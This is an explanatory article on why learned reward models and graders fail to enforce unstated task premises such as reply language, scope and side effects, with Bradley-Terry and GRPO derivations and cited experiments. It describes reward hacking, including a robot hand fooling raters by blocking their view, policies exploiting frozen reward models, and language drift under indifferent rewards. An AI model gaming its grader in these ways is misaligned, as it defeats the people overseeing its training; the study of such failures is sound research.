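# Unstated Task Premises That Learned Reward Models Do Not Enforce

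## What does a request leave unsaid, and how is a model graded on it?

A reward model is a neural network that scores the output of a language model. Developers fit it to human or AI judgements about which of two answers is better, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. These judgements reflect differences between the answers, so they carry little information about conditions that both answers meet, such as being in the user's language. Such a condition is an unstated premise if neither the request nor the grading instructions state it. A reward model may not penalise an answer that breaks an unstated premise, and then the score does nothing to keep the language model from drifting towards such answers.

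Suppose a user writes in Ukrainian to ask how to get limescale out of a kettle. The model produces two answers, both in Ukrainian. One gives an amount of citric acid and a soaking time, while the other recommends "something acidic" and stops there. A rater prefers the answer with the amounts. The rater never had to decide whether an answer in English would do, because neither answer was in English. Several other things went without saying too:

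| Premise | What the rater assumes about the kettle answer | A breach |
|---|---|---|
| Language | It is in Ukrainian | The same advice in English |
| Question | It explains how to remove limescale | An accurate account of how limescale forms |
| Format | The user can read it and follow it at the sink | The same steps in a data format meant for programs |
| Scope | It says and does as much as the user asked for, and no more | A long guide to the care of kitchen appliances |
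| Addressee | It speaks to the person who asked | A note to the grader arguing that the answer is complete |
| No side effects | Nothing else changes in the world | An order for a new kettle on the user's saved card |

The last row matters only for a model that can act as well as write.

AI companies have begun to write such premises down. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), a public document on how the company wants its Claude models to behave, has a category of "background desiderata", which are implicit standards that users might not mention even if asked to state their goals. For example, a programmer may not want the model to switch to another coding language. The document also warns against interpreting the scope of a request too literally or too liberally. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several, but a user who asks for better flow in an essay probably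 does not want its content changed. A model that fixes one bug should point out others it notices, without necessarily fixing them. The document treats the addressee premise as a question of whom the model works for. A model that translates for one person in a conversation acts for that person and not for the other party. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, the model should treat them as information, not as orders.

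Format is harder to determine, because reasonable users want different things. OpenAI (2025) asked in its Model Spec, a public description of intended model behaviour, whether a bare request for code calls for a detailed explanation or just working code. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's defaults as a "best guess" for when nobody has stated a preference. The same text covers side effects, with advice to minimise irreversible actions and keep actions in proportion to the objective.

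Models miss requirements that users leave unstated. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) wrote 205 scenarios for a simulated phone assistant. In one, the user asks it to "delete old documents to free up space" but doesn't say that it should keep active projects and files without a backup. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed, so this result does not estimate how often ordinary requests go wrong.

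A newer result suggests that models often miss unstated requirements because the prompt omits them, not because they lack the ability to meet them. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tested whether models choose correctly between options such as acting and asking for clarification, and whether the response then contains what that choice requires. An automatic checker accepted 50.79% of responses from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under the original prompts, and 94.40% once the prompts stated the required content.

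### Why people leave premises out

It would seem to follow that users should just say everything. People do not talk that way, and the philosopher Paul Grice, in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), gave the standard account of why they need not. Conversation is normally a joint effort, and each party expects the other to contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that point. Grice named this the cooperative principle and sorted more specific maxims under it: give as much information as the exchange needs and no more, say only what you believe and have evidence for, be relevant, be clear. They have counterparts outside talk. If you are helping to mend a car and I need four screws, I expect four, not two or six, and I don't have to add "and not six". The maxim on quantity covers much of what the table lists as scope, relevance covers the question, and clarity covers part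 of format. Grice has no maxim about replying in the language of the question, though the general principle plainly reaches it. (Later theories modify the maxims or replace them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.)

Grice was for a time attracted to the idea that cooperation in talk is "quasi-contractual", but found that it fit quarrels and letters badly. The comparison with contracts works better for instructions to a machine. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, start from the finding in law and economics that real contracts always have gaps, because the parties cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of the conditions that matter. They argue that reward functions have gaps for parallel reasons. In their example, a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room knocks over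 a vase in its path, because the reward does not account for vases. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase, because law and custom add an implied term to the contract, and a worker who ignores it risks paying for the vase, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call gaps in the reward "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and conjecture that any robust remedy must draw on norms from outside the reward.

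A language model has one advantage over the box-carrying robot. It has learned from an enormous amount of human text, in which questions in Ukrainian mostly get answers in Ukrainian, so it already follows many of the implied terms by habit when reward training begins. But training doesn't necessarily penalize the model for breaking these habits, and whether they survive depends on how the scoring works.

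### How scores become behaviour

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks it into three steps: collect feedback, fit a reward model to it, and optimise the language model against the reward model.

Feedback commonly takes the form of preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. The raters work from instructions, and an instruction to choose the more helpful answer leaves out the output language, just as the user did. As of 2023, Casper and colleagues knew of no public research on how the framing of these instructions affects the result. Raters also judge only what they can see. In one case described in the survey by Casper and colleagues, people rated flat images of a robotic hand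 that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because the raters could not distinguish this from grasping. Similarly, a rater who reads the kettle answer cannot see side effects, because the text looks the same whether or not the model has also ordered a kettle.

Developers then adjust the reward model until its scores agree with the raters' choices as often as possible. It can then score answers that no person has read. A reward model is one kind of grader, which is anything that scores outputs during training. A judge is a language model that developers prompt, or train further, to score or compare outputs. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter used GPT-5.2 as a judge for evaluation. They gave it a list of criteria and a log of what the phone assistant had done, and it marked each criterion pass or fail. One criterion was whether the assistant had checked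 for a backup before it deleted anything. The judge could detect the breach because its instructions mentioned backups, although the user never did. A verifier is a fixed test, such as a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution.

The last step is reinforcement learning. Researchers call the language model at this stage the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible outputs. The policy produces outputs, the grader scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A common method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, which draws several outputs for the same prompt, compares each score with the group's average, and reinforces the outputs above it. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, used groups of eight to train translation models. If one of eight answers to the kettle question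 is in English and scores above the group's average, the update makes English answers to Ukrainian questions a little more likely, and no human looks at the eight answers along the way.

Most recipes include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model, typically the policy as it stood before this round of training. Since the reference model answers Ukrainian questions in Ukrainian, the penalty partly protects premises that nobody has listed. But developers often set its weight low (Liu and colleagues used 0.01), and according to *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), some recent recipes with plenty of fresh training data drop the penalty altogether and get better results. *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that such a penalty limits how far a policy can drift but does not repair a reward that the policy can exploit.

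### Three cases

If a trained model answers the kettle question in English, the grader may have scored answers the same in either language, it may have rewarded the switch to English, or the switch may have had nothing to do with the grader. Later sections sort their evidence by these three cases because the remedies differ.

An indifferent grader gives the same score whether or not an answer meets the premise. Liu and colleagues found something close to this in MetricX, a learned metric that scores translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). In their example, a model was asked to translate an English sentence into Chinese. MetricX gave a Korean translation −2.36, which is near the top of the scale and between the scores of two flawed Chinese translations. One of these gave the whole translation twice and scored −2.91, and the other added an invented clause and scored −2.05.

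Verifiers can also leave a requirement unenforced. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) describes mathematics training in which the model should put its final answer in a box. When the verifier found no box, it used the last number in the text, so a correct answer earned credit with or without one, and some runs drifted away from boxing their answers. After the drifting configurations were retrained with a strict verifier, none of 204 evaluations on one model showed drift, and none of 1,584 on another. This is good evidence that the lenient verifier made the drift possible. Leniency did not always lead to drift, which appeared mainly in long or fast training, and one of the models drifted only when the reward also included a term for length.

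In the second case the grader scores the breach above compliance. Liu and colleagues report that a quality metric gives a perfect score to an output that only repeats the source sentence, and that models trained on such metrics can end up producing these copies in some language directions. This can happen even when the reward penalizes the breach, if the penalty is too small. *SHUSH* (2026) analyses a reward for a video assistant that should speak only during certain stretches of a video. The penalties for speaking at other times add up to at most 0.5, while a single perfect answer earns at least 0.525 when there are five or fewer stretches to answer. An assistant unsure of when to speak can therefore gain by talking too much.

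Finally, the model may break the premise for reasons unrelated to the grader. For example, a model that has seen far more Russian than Ukrainian text might slip into Russian over a rare technical term. The grader would mark this down, but the prompts that cause it rarely came up in training. OpenAI gives general reasons to expect such lapses: no training process covers every context, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. A stricter grader would help little unless the training prompts also changed.

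To tell these cases apart, one can test the grader directly on a violation pair, two answers that differ only in that one breaks a single premise. Equal scores mean that the premise doesn't affect the grade, a higher score for the breach means that the grader rewards it, and a clearly lower score suggests that the cause lies elsewhere. A finished model's behaviour alone can't show which case applies. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures and found that agents often acted without first looking at, for example, the user's calendar. This could be a lack of skill, but one would also expect it from a model whose grader never checked whether it had looked.

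## Why do comparisons teach nothing about what both answers get right?

Developers usually fit reward models with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a score, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

With equal scores the chance is 50%, and with a lead of 2 it is 88%. For a reward model the competitors are two answers to the same prompt, and r is the score that the network gives each of them. Training lowers the average of this loss over all preference pairs:

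loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is small when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and it does not change if both scores rise by the same amount. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device.

The consequence for premises is easiest to see when the reward is a weighted sum of features, a version of the model that statisticians have studied since the 1970s, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recounts. Write fₖ for the value of feature k in an answer and wₖ for its weight, so that r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … . Let dₖ be the value of feature k in the chosen answer minus its value in the rejected one. The difference in score is then m = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …, and the loss is −log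 σ(m). Its derivative with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), and m grows by dₖ for each unit of wₖ, so the chain rule gives

∂loss/∂wₖ = −(1 − σ(m)) × dₖ

Gradient descent moves each weight against its gradient, which here means a step of η(1 − σ(m))dₖ, where η is the step size. The factor 1 − σ(m) is the probability that the model still gives to the rejected answer, so a pair that the model gets badly wrong produces a large step. If a feature has the same value in both answers, dₖ is zero and so is the step. When that holds for every pair in the data, the weight stays where it started. (Many training set-ups also shrink all weights a little at each step, and then a weight without any gradient decays towards zero.)

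### The kettle question with two features

We can give each answer to the earlier Ukrainian question about limescale two features: content quality, from 0 to 1, and language, which is 1 for Ukrainian and 0 for any other. The weights on both features start at zero. In the first pair, both answers are in Ukrainian. The one that gives the amount of citric acid has a content value of 0.9, and the vague one has 0.3. With a step size of 1, the content weight changes by 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.3 and the language weight by 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0.

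Suppose that the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a weight of 4 on content and 4.6 on language. The weight on language means that, of two equally good answers, they would choose the Ukrainian one 99% of the time. After enough all-Ukrainian pairs the content weight settles at 4, while the language weight is still 0. Here is how a Ukrainian answer then compares with a slightly better English one:

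| Answer | Content | Language | Score with the raters' weights | Score with the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.8 | 1 | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| English | 0.9 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The raters would choose the English answer 1.5% of the time, but the fitted reward gives it a 60% chance of winning. The raters cared more about language than about anything else, but the data don't reflect that preference.

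League tables in sport have the same limitation. If teams in two football leagues play only within their own league, the results rank the teams in each league but cannot show which league is stronger. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the equivalent condition for reward models, which is that scores can be meaningfully compared only between answers or features that similar training comparisons connect.

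### When a few pairs break the premise

If 1% of the pairs set a Ukrainian answer against an English one with equally good content, the language weight starts to move, because each of these violation pairs has a language difference of 1 or −1. The weight stops moving when the model's predictions match the raters' choices, at log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6, which is the raters' own weight. The share of violation pairs changes how fast the weight reaches this value, but not the value itself. At the start, the language weight moves about fifty times more slowly than the content weight does on pairs with a content gap of 0.6.

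The weight also rises more slowly as it gets larger, because the model already assigns a higher probability to raters choosing the Ukrainian answer. Starting from 0, reaching 4 takes about thirty times as many pairs as reaching 1. At a weight of 1, an English answer still scores higher if its content is more than 0.25 better. The Ukrainian answer scores higher regardless of content only when the weight is above 4. If raters are inconsistent and choose the Ukrainian answer in only 90% of the violation pairs, the weight settles at 2.2, and an English answer still scores higher if its content is more than 0.55 better.

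The fitted weight on language can even have the wrong sign. Suppose many raters read English well, so their own weight on language is only 1, and the English answers in the data come from a stronger model, with content that is 0.5 better. The better content adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 points, so the raters choose the English answer 73% of the time even though they would rather read Ukrainian. If the content feature captures the whole advantage, the fitted language weight is still 1. But if the advantage lies in something the feature misses, such as whether the chemistry is right, only language is left to explain the choices. The fitted weight is then −1, and the reward model scores an English answer above an equally good Ukrainian one.

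Real reward models make this kind of error. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that they learn to exploit surface cues that predict the chosen answer in their training data. It proposes estimating how each training pair influences the bias, reweighting the pairs, and retraining. This could help with the English answers from a stronger model, but not with the all-Ukrainian data, where both answers in every pair are in the same language and reweighting cannot create a difference.

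### More data of the same kind does not help

The cancellation does not depend on the reward being a weighted sum. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, for any class of reward functions, the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus the average divergence between the true and predicted probabilities that one answer beats the other. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data, so pairs that never appear do not affect the loss. The best possible fit therefore recovers the raters' preferences on the kinds of pairs they judged, but the theorem does not guarantee this for other pairs.

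Pukdee and colleagues also define connectivity, which measures how well the training pairs distinguish candidate rewards, relative to how much those rewards differ on the answers that matter later. Their bound on the learned reward's error has connectivity in the denominator. In the kettle example, the raters' reward and the fitted reward agree on every training pair but disagree when English answers are included, so connectivity is zero and the bound is infinite.

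They tested the idea by training a separate linear reward on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, all on top of the same fixed language model, and measuring accuracy on test pairs from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. Two datasets that concentrate on safety had low connectivity to the test pairs, and the rewards trained on them reached 74% and 75%. A third dataset had much higher connectivity, and its reward reached 78%, although it separated chosen from rejected answers less widely. Training on UltraFeedback's own pairs gave the highest accuracy, 82%, despite lower connectivity than the third dataset. The test used only four datasets and concerned broad differences in subject matter, not premises, but the results suggest that developers could compute which distinctions a real dataset covers.

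Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found a similar limit even with unlimited data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They studied agents that move between states, and assumed that raters make errors exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Under these assumptions, infinitely many comparisons of full courses of behaviour still leave the reward completely unconstrained on any step that the agent cannot reach in the training environment. If the learned reward is then used in an environment with very different reachable states, its values there depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some explanations of the data over others.

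A language model can write an English answer at any time, so English answers are reachable in this sense, but the comparisons contain none. The effect on the learned reward is the same as if they were unreachable, because in both cases no observation constrains the score.

The problem remains even if a model does not give each answer a single score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that such a score depends on which policy wrote the training answers, because it implicitly compares an answer with the others in the data. They propose a model that reads both answers together and predicts which one people prefer. The correct prediction for a given pair does not depend on how often the pair occurs. However, if the training data contain no pair with one Ukrainian and one English answer, this model also has to guess.

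### Deep networks guess, and the guess can go either way

In a real reward model nobody chooses a feature called "language". The network starts as a pretrained language model, which turns the prompt and the answer into a long list of numbers, its hidden representation. A final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of these numbers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one training pair changes the score of an answer outside the training data, under the assumption that only the final layer learns:

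change in score = η(1 − σ(m)) × ⟨h(new), h(chosen) − h(rejected)⟩

Here h is the hidden representation and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two lists of numbers point in similar directions and zero when they are perpendicular. For an English and a Ukrainian version of the same answer, the gap between their scores changes by the inner product of the English-minus-Ukrainian difference in h and the chosen-minus-rejected difference in h. The cancellation in the two-feature example requires these differences to be perpendicular, and in a real network they may not be.

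So a pair can change the reward for language even though both of its answers are in Ukrainian. This may help if raters often rejected answers that missed the question and the pretrained network represents an answer in the wrong language as a similar kind of failure, because the score of English answers will then fall too. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) similarly suggests that systems which have already learned high-level concepts close to what users intend might need much less feedback to learn the right reward. But the change could also do harm, for instance if the chosen answers contain more technical vocabulary and the network associates that vocabulary with English.

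Razin and colleagues found that a detail of a reward model's design can greatly affect how it generalizes. They trained two kinds of reward model on the same data and from the same language models. One kind had the final scoring layer described above. The other scored an answer by how much training had raised its probability under the language model. In the training data, the chosen answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds ranked these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the kind with a scoring layer was still 100% accurate, but the other was right about 2% of the time. Accuracy on the training data could not have revealed this difference.

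They also tested reward models on answers they had translated into French or Spanish. The models with a scoring layer lost some accuracy, but less than the others. Both answers in each test pair were in the same language, so the test shows that judgements of content carry over between languages, but not whether the models would mark an answer down for being in French.

A guess can also end up rewarding a broken premise, even when no pair in the data is misleading. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot to feed a person with a spoon. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. In those examples, a reward for reducing the distance to the mouth gives the same ranking as a reward for moving the spoon backwards, towards the head. The reward model learned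 the second, and the robot tried to move the spoon behind the person's head. The unstated premise was that the spoon should stay in front of the face, and almost every example met it. The reward model rewarded breaking this premise because it extended a trend from the data into a region where the trend no longer held.

These results come from small models and simulated robots, and they do not predict how a particular large reward model will score an English answer. Finding out requires measuring that model's scores on violation pairs.

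### Held-out accuracy does not reveal the gap

The standard check on a reward model is its accuracy on held-out pairs, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. Three rewards for the kettle question could all give content a weight of 4 but give language weights of 4.6, 0 and −10. If every answer in the test set is in Ukrainian, the language term adds the same amount to both scores in each pair. The three rewards then produce identical score differences, so they have the same accuracy, loss and confidence in each prediction, no matter how many such pairs are tested.

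A few breaches in the test set barely change the measured accuracy. If 5 pairs in 1,000 contain a breach, a reward model that gets all five wrong loses half a percentage point of accuracy. That is less than the sampling error on 1,000 pairs, which is about 1.3 points for a model that is right about 80% of the time.

Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification for a reward that does well on held-out data but leads to poor behaviour when a policy optimises it. They demonstrated it on three simulated robot tasks with more than 52,000 preference pairs each:

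| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave higher scores to the bad policies than to the good ones, so poor optimisation does not explain the failures. In the first task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the held-out data, but it gave a very high score to a folded arm that also spun fast. Across the experiments, accuracy on held-out data was only weakly related to how well the resulting policy did, and in some cases higher accuracy went with a worse policy.

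### Correcting one bias can create another

A developer who learns that a reward model neglects or favours some feature can correct the score for it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, examined whether a fixed test set can then show that the correction worked. They call the test set's mix of prompts and answers the audit distribution, and contrast it with the answers that the policy writes after training on the corrected reward. The correction removes the reward's dependence on one spurious feature, meaning a feature such as length that has no bearing on true quality. They distinguish four main outcomes:

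| Outcome | True quality of the policy's answers | Other spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | Do not shift |
| Contaminated success | Rises | At least one shifts |
| Bias substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one shifts |
| Overcorrection | Falls | Do not shift |

Their theorem is that all four outcomes can occur with exactly the same audit results. The original reward, the correction, the true reward, the features, the test data and the strength of the KL penalty are the same in each case, and only the reference policy (the KL penalty's reference model) differs. No score that depends on the test data alone, including ranking accuracy, can tell the outcomes apart, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every test answer.

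The proof uses a simple model in which features follow a normal distribution and rewards are weighted sums. If each feature has a variance of 1 and the original reward gives length a weight of a, removing that weight changes the average of a second feature in the policy's answers by −ρa/β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty and ρ is the correlation between length and the second feature in the reference policy's answers. If the second feature is confidence and the reference policy's shorter answers tend to sound more confident, ρ is negative, and the correction makes the policy's answers sound more confident as well as shorter. The test data can't reveal ρ, because other models or people may have written the test answers.

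The result assumes that the policy answers in a single turn and that training finds the exact optimum of reward minus KL penalty. Rewards and features must be bounded on the reference policy's answers, and no feature may be a combination of the others in the test data. For each test answer, there must also be a possible answer that differs from it in only one feature. Lamparth and colleagues concede that this last condition can fail in natural language, since a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks. The theorem shows that the four outcomes can look alike, but not how often a correction goes wrong.

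They did produce a case in practice. Using GRPO, they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a public reward model, with and without a penalty on length. As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have concluded that the penalty worked. Runs without the penalty showed no such decline, which suggests that the penalty caused it, though they tested only one policy and one reward model. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough to rule out this kind of problem.

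The theorem concerns features that vary in the test data. If no test answer breaks a premise, the problem is simpler and worse, because the data can't show how the reward depends on that premise. The theorem becomes relevant once a developer has found an unenforced premise and added a reward term for it. For example, if the reference policy's Ukrainian answers tend to be longer than its English ones, the same formula implies that a new reward for answering in Ukrainian also makes answers longer.

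A second theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that three things are enough to tell the outcomes apart: the answers of the policies trained with and without the correction, the true quality of those answers, and a list of the spurious features to watch. A shift in a feature missing from the list goes unnoticed. Leike and colleagues similarly warned in 2018 that if people divide the evaluation of a task into parts and leave out one aspect, the agent may optimise that aspect in an arbitrary direction.

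### Feedback on what the policy now writes

Leike and colleagues treated the underlying difficulty as distribution shift. A learned model typically gives meaningful predictions only for inputs like those it trained on, but a reward model also has to score behaviour the policy has not yet tried, so that it can discourage bad behaviour. They knew of no principled solution. They discussed partial remedies, including more varied training data, a detector that passes unfamiliar cases to a person, and online feedback, in which raters keep judging the policy's new outputs and the reward model keeps learning from them. They also reproduced a result from Atari games in which an agent trained against a reward model that had stopped learning. The agent's score from the reward model went up while its real score in the game collapsed.

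Online feedback would eventually fix the problem in the kettle example. Once the policy writes some answers in English, new pairs compare them with Ukrainian ones, so the language difference is no longer zero and training begins to change the language weight. But this starts only after the policy has begun to break the premise, and it works only if the raters object. Until then, the missing weight may do no harm. Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity in a reward is not a problem when every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome, and the language weight has no effect if the policy never writes in English.

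## If the reward is indifferent to a premise, why would training move the model off it?

A reward that ignores language does not by itself push a model towards English. If English and Ukrainian answers to the kettle question earn the same on average, the English ones will beat their group in some updates and lose in others, and over many updates the effects roughly cancel. Drift needs three conditions at once:

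1. The policy already breaks the premise some of the time.
2. Answers that break it tend to earn more, for whatever reason.
3. Nothing else holds the policy in place, such as a strong KL penalty or another term in the reward.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that when a model writes out its reasoning before answering and the reward depends only on the final answer, the wording of the reasoning can move arbitrarily far from ordinary human language without any loss of reward. They stress that such a reward permits this drift but does not cause it. They also trained three small models on school mathematics, once with reinforcement learning and once on worked examples, and tested how easy the reasoning was to follow by asking other models to guess the final answer from part of it. Llama and Gemma, which could solve almost none of the problems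 beforehand, wrote reasoning that was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after training on examples. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, and its reasoning was about equally easy to follow either way. The experiments used one dataset and models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, but they show that training with an indifferent reward does not always change the wording.

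### One group of eight answers

GRPO turns the scores in a group into advantages:

Aₖ = (rₖ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the kettle question, two of them in English. The fitted reward from the previous section gives content a weight of 4 and language a weight of 0. The English answers have slightly better content, perhaps because the policy learned most of its chemistry from English text.

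| Answers | Content | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in English | 0.9 | 3.6 | +1.34 |
| Two in Ukrainian | 0.8 | 3.2 | +0.45 |
| Two in Ukrainian | 0.7 | 2.8 | −0.45 |
| Two in Ukrainian | 0.6 | 2.4 | −1.34 |

To see what this does to the choice of language, let p be the probability that the policy answers in English, and let ℓ = log(p/(1 − p)) be the log-odds. If we treat language as a single adjustable setting of the policy, one update with step size η gives

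change in ℓ = η × p(1 − p) × (average English advantage − average Ukrainian advantage)

Here p is 0.25 and the two averages are 1.34 and −0.45, so with a step size of 1 the log-odds rise by 0.34 and the English share goes from 25% to 32%. If the gap in advantage stays the same, the next two updates raise the share to 41% and then 51%. This happens even though the reward only gives higher scores to better content. Real steps are far smaller, so the same rise takes many more updates.

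Dividing by the standard deviation also lets a tiny gap in scores produce a strong push. If all six Ukrainian answers scored 3.00 and both English ones 3.01, the advantages would be −0.58 and +1.73, a stronger push than in the table. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, guarded against this in one of their training runs by never dividing by less than 0.05, which would cut the 1.73 to 0.15. In the part of that run devoted to instruction following in Indian languages, 44% of groups had a standard deviation below 0.05.

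### Breaches must occur, and they must go with reward

The factor p(1 − p) is zero if the policy never writes in English, because an update can only reinforce answers that the policy produces. If one answer in a thousand is in English, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain an English answer. With a constant gap in advantage, raising the share of English answers from 0.1% to 50% takes about 76 times as many updates as raising it from 10% to 50%. A rare breach can therefore stay rare through a short training run and become common in a longer one.

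Raj and colleagues measured whether breaches of a premise correlated with reward in a real training run. Their model covers English and eight Indian languages, and the rewards in this run included no term for language. For prompts that had some answers in Latin script and others in an Indian script, the Latin-script answers earned 0.168 more reward on average (95% confidence interval 0.149 to 0.187). The gap was about 0.25 on tasks that required structured data or office tools, where a grader can accept English field names and commands, and close to zero in mathematics.

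This is an association. The Latin-script answers may have been correct more often or better formatted, and the overall gap fell to 0.066 when Raj and colleagues included very short answers. But the update formula contains only the average advantage in each language, so drift can occur even if the grader has no preference for English itself. The explanation does affect the remedy. If English answers score higher because they are correct more often, better training in the other languages would shrink the gap.

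Groups with both scripts also became rarer during training, making up 1.7% of groups in fresh samples at step 20 and none at step 40. Once every answer in a group is in the same script, comparing them cannot change the choice of script. A policy that has drifted completely will not drift back under the same procedure, even if the developer adds a penalty for the wrong script, because every answer in the group incurs the same penalty.

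### What the KL penalty charges for a switch

With a KL penalty, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where β is the penalty's weight and the KL divergence is the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) over the policy's own outputs. If a share q of the reference model's outputs are in the wrong language, and the policy's share is p, then

KL ≥ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

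In the translation experiments by Liu and colleagues, training on a quality metric alone raised the share of wrong-language outputs from 7.67% to 92.43%. If the policy changes only how often it uses each language, and not what it writes in either, the KL divergence is 2.30 − 0.19 = 2.11 nats. At the KL weight of 0.01 that they used, the penalty is about 0.02, whereas GRPO advantages are typically around 1. An average advantage just 0.025 higher for wrong-language outputs than for the others is enough to offset the penalty.

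The calculation is a rough guide because both percentages are averages over many language directions, such as Arabic to Swahili, and the model may have switched completely in some and hardly at all in others. Adding up the penalty direction by direction could only give a higher total. However, even a complete switch produces a divergence of only log(1/q), where q is the share of the reference model's outputs that were in the wrong language. That is 6.9 nats if q is one in a thousand and 13.8 if it is one in a million. At a weight of 0.01, the penalties are 0.07 and 0.14. Implementations also estimate the divergence token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). If they then average over the tokens of an output, and the first token settles the language, the penalty for the switch is divided by the number of tokens and is smaller still.

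The penalty does not stop drift at a fixed boundary. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows, for a policy with two classes of output, that it pulls the log-odds back in proportion to how far they have moved from the reference model's. Drift therefore stops where the pull equals the push:

ℓ − ℓ(reference) = gap in advantage / β

Going from 7.67% to 92.43% raises the log-odds by 5.0. With a KL penalty weight of 0.01, a lasting reward gap of 0.05 is enough to maintain that increase, but with a weight of 1 the gap would have to be 5. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a similar balance for GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards, in which the chance of success, if it settles, settles at a level that depends on the reference model's chance.

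A much heavier penalty would keep the language from drifting, but it would also limit desirable changes. Sullivan and Koller proved that any cap on drift lowers the best reward a policy can reach. Their measure of drift covers the final answers as well as the reasoning, so a policy that only becomes more certain of the right answer also counts as drifting. The theorem therefore does not show that a model must write strangely to score well, or how much a given cap would reduce the reward.

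### A model that shifted to Chinese

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of drift under controlled conditions in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They used Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model from Google, and multiple-choice science questions, each labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They trained the model on about 2,000 examples to behave in two modes. When it reasoned in English, it was to answer A questions correctly and refuse B questions. When it reasoned in Chinese, it was to do the reverse. The model learned both modes well, and it reasoned in Chinese about 40% of the time when given no instruction about language.

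They then trained it with GRPO for 200 steps on B questions only, with groups of four and a KL weight of 0.04. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and reasoning language had no effect on it. These are averages over three runs, each tested on 200 new questions of each type:

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese reasoning on B questions | 42% | 97% |
| Correct answers on B questions | 38% | 87% |
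| Chinese reasoning on A questions | 40% | 95% |
| Correct answers on A questions | 55% | 11% |

All three conditions for drift were present. The model already reasoned in Chinese in many of its answers. On B questions, Chinese reasoning led to a correct answer 88% of the time, while English reasoning led to a refusal 98% of the time. The KL penalty was too weak to matter. By the formula above, raising the share of Chinese reasoning from 42% to 97% gives a KL divergence of about 0.72 nats, which is a penalty of 0.03 at a weight of 0.04, while the average reward rose by 0.49.

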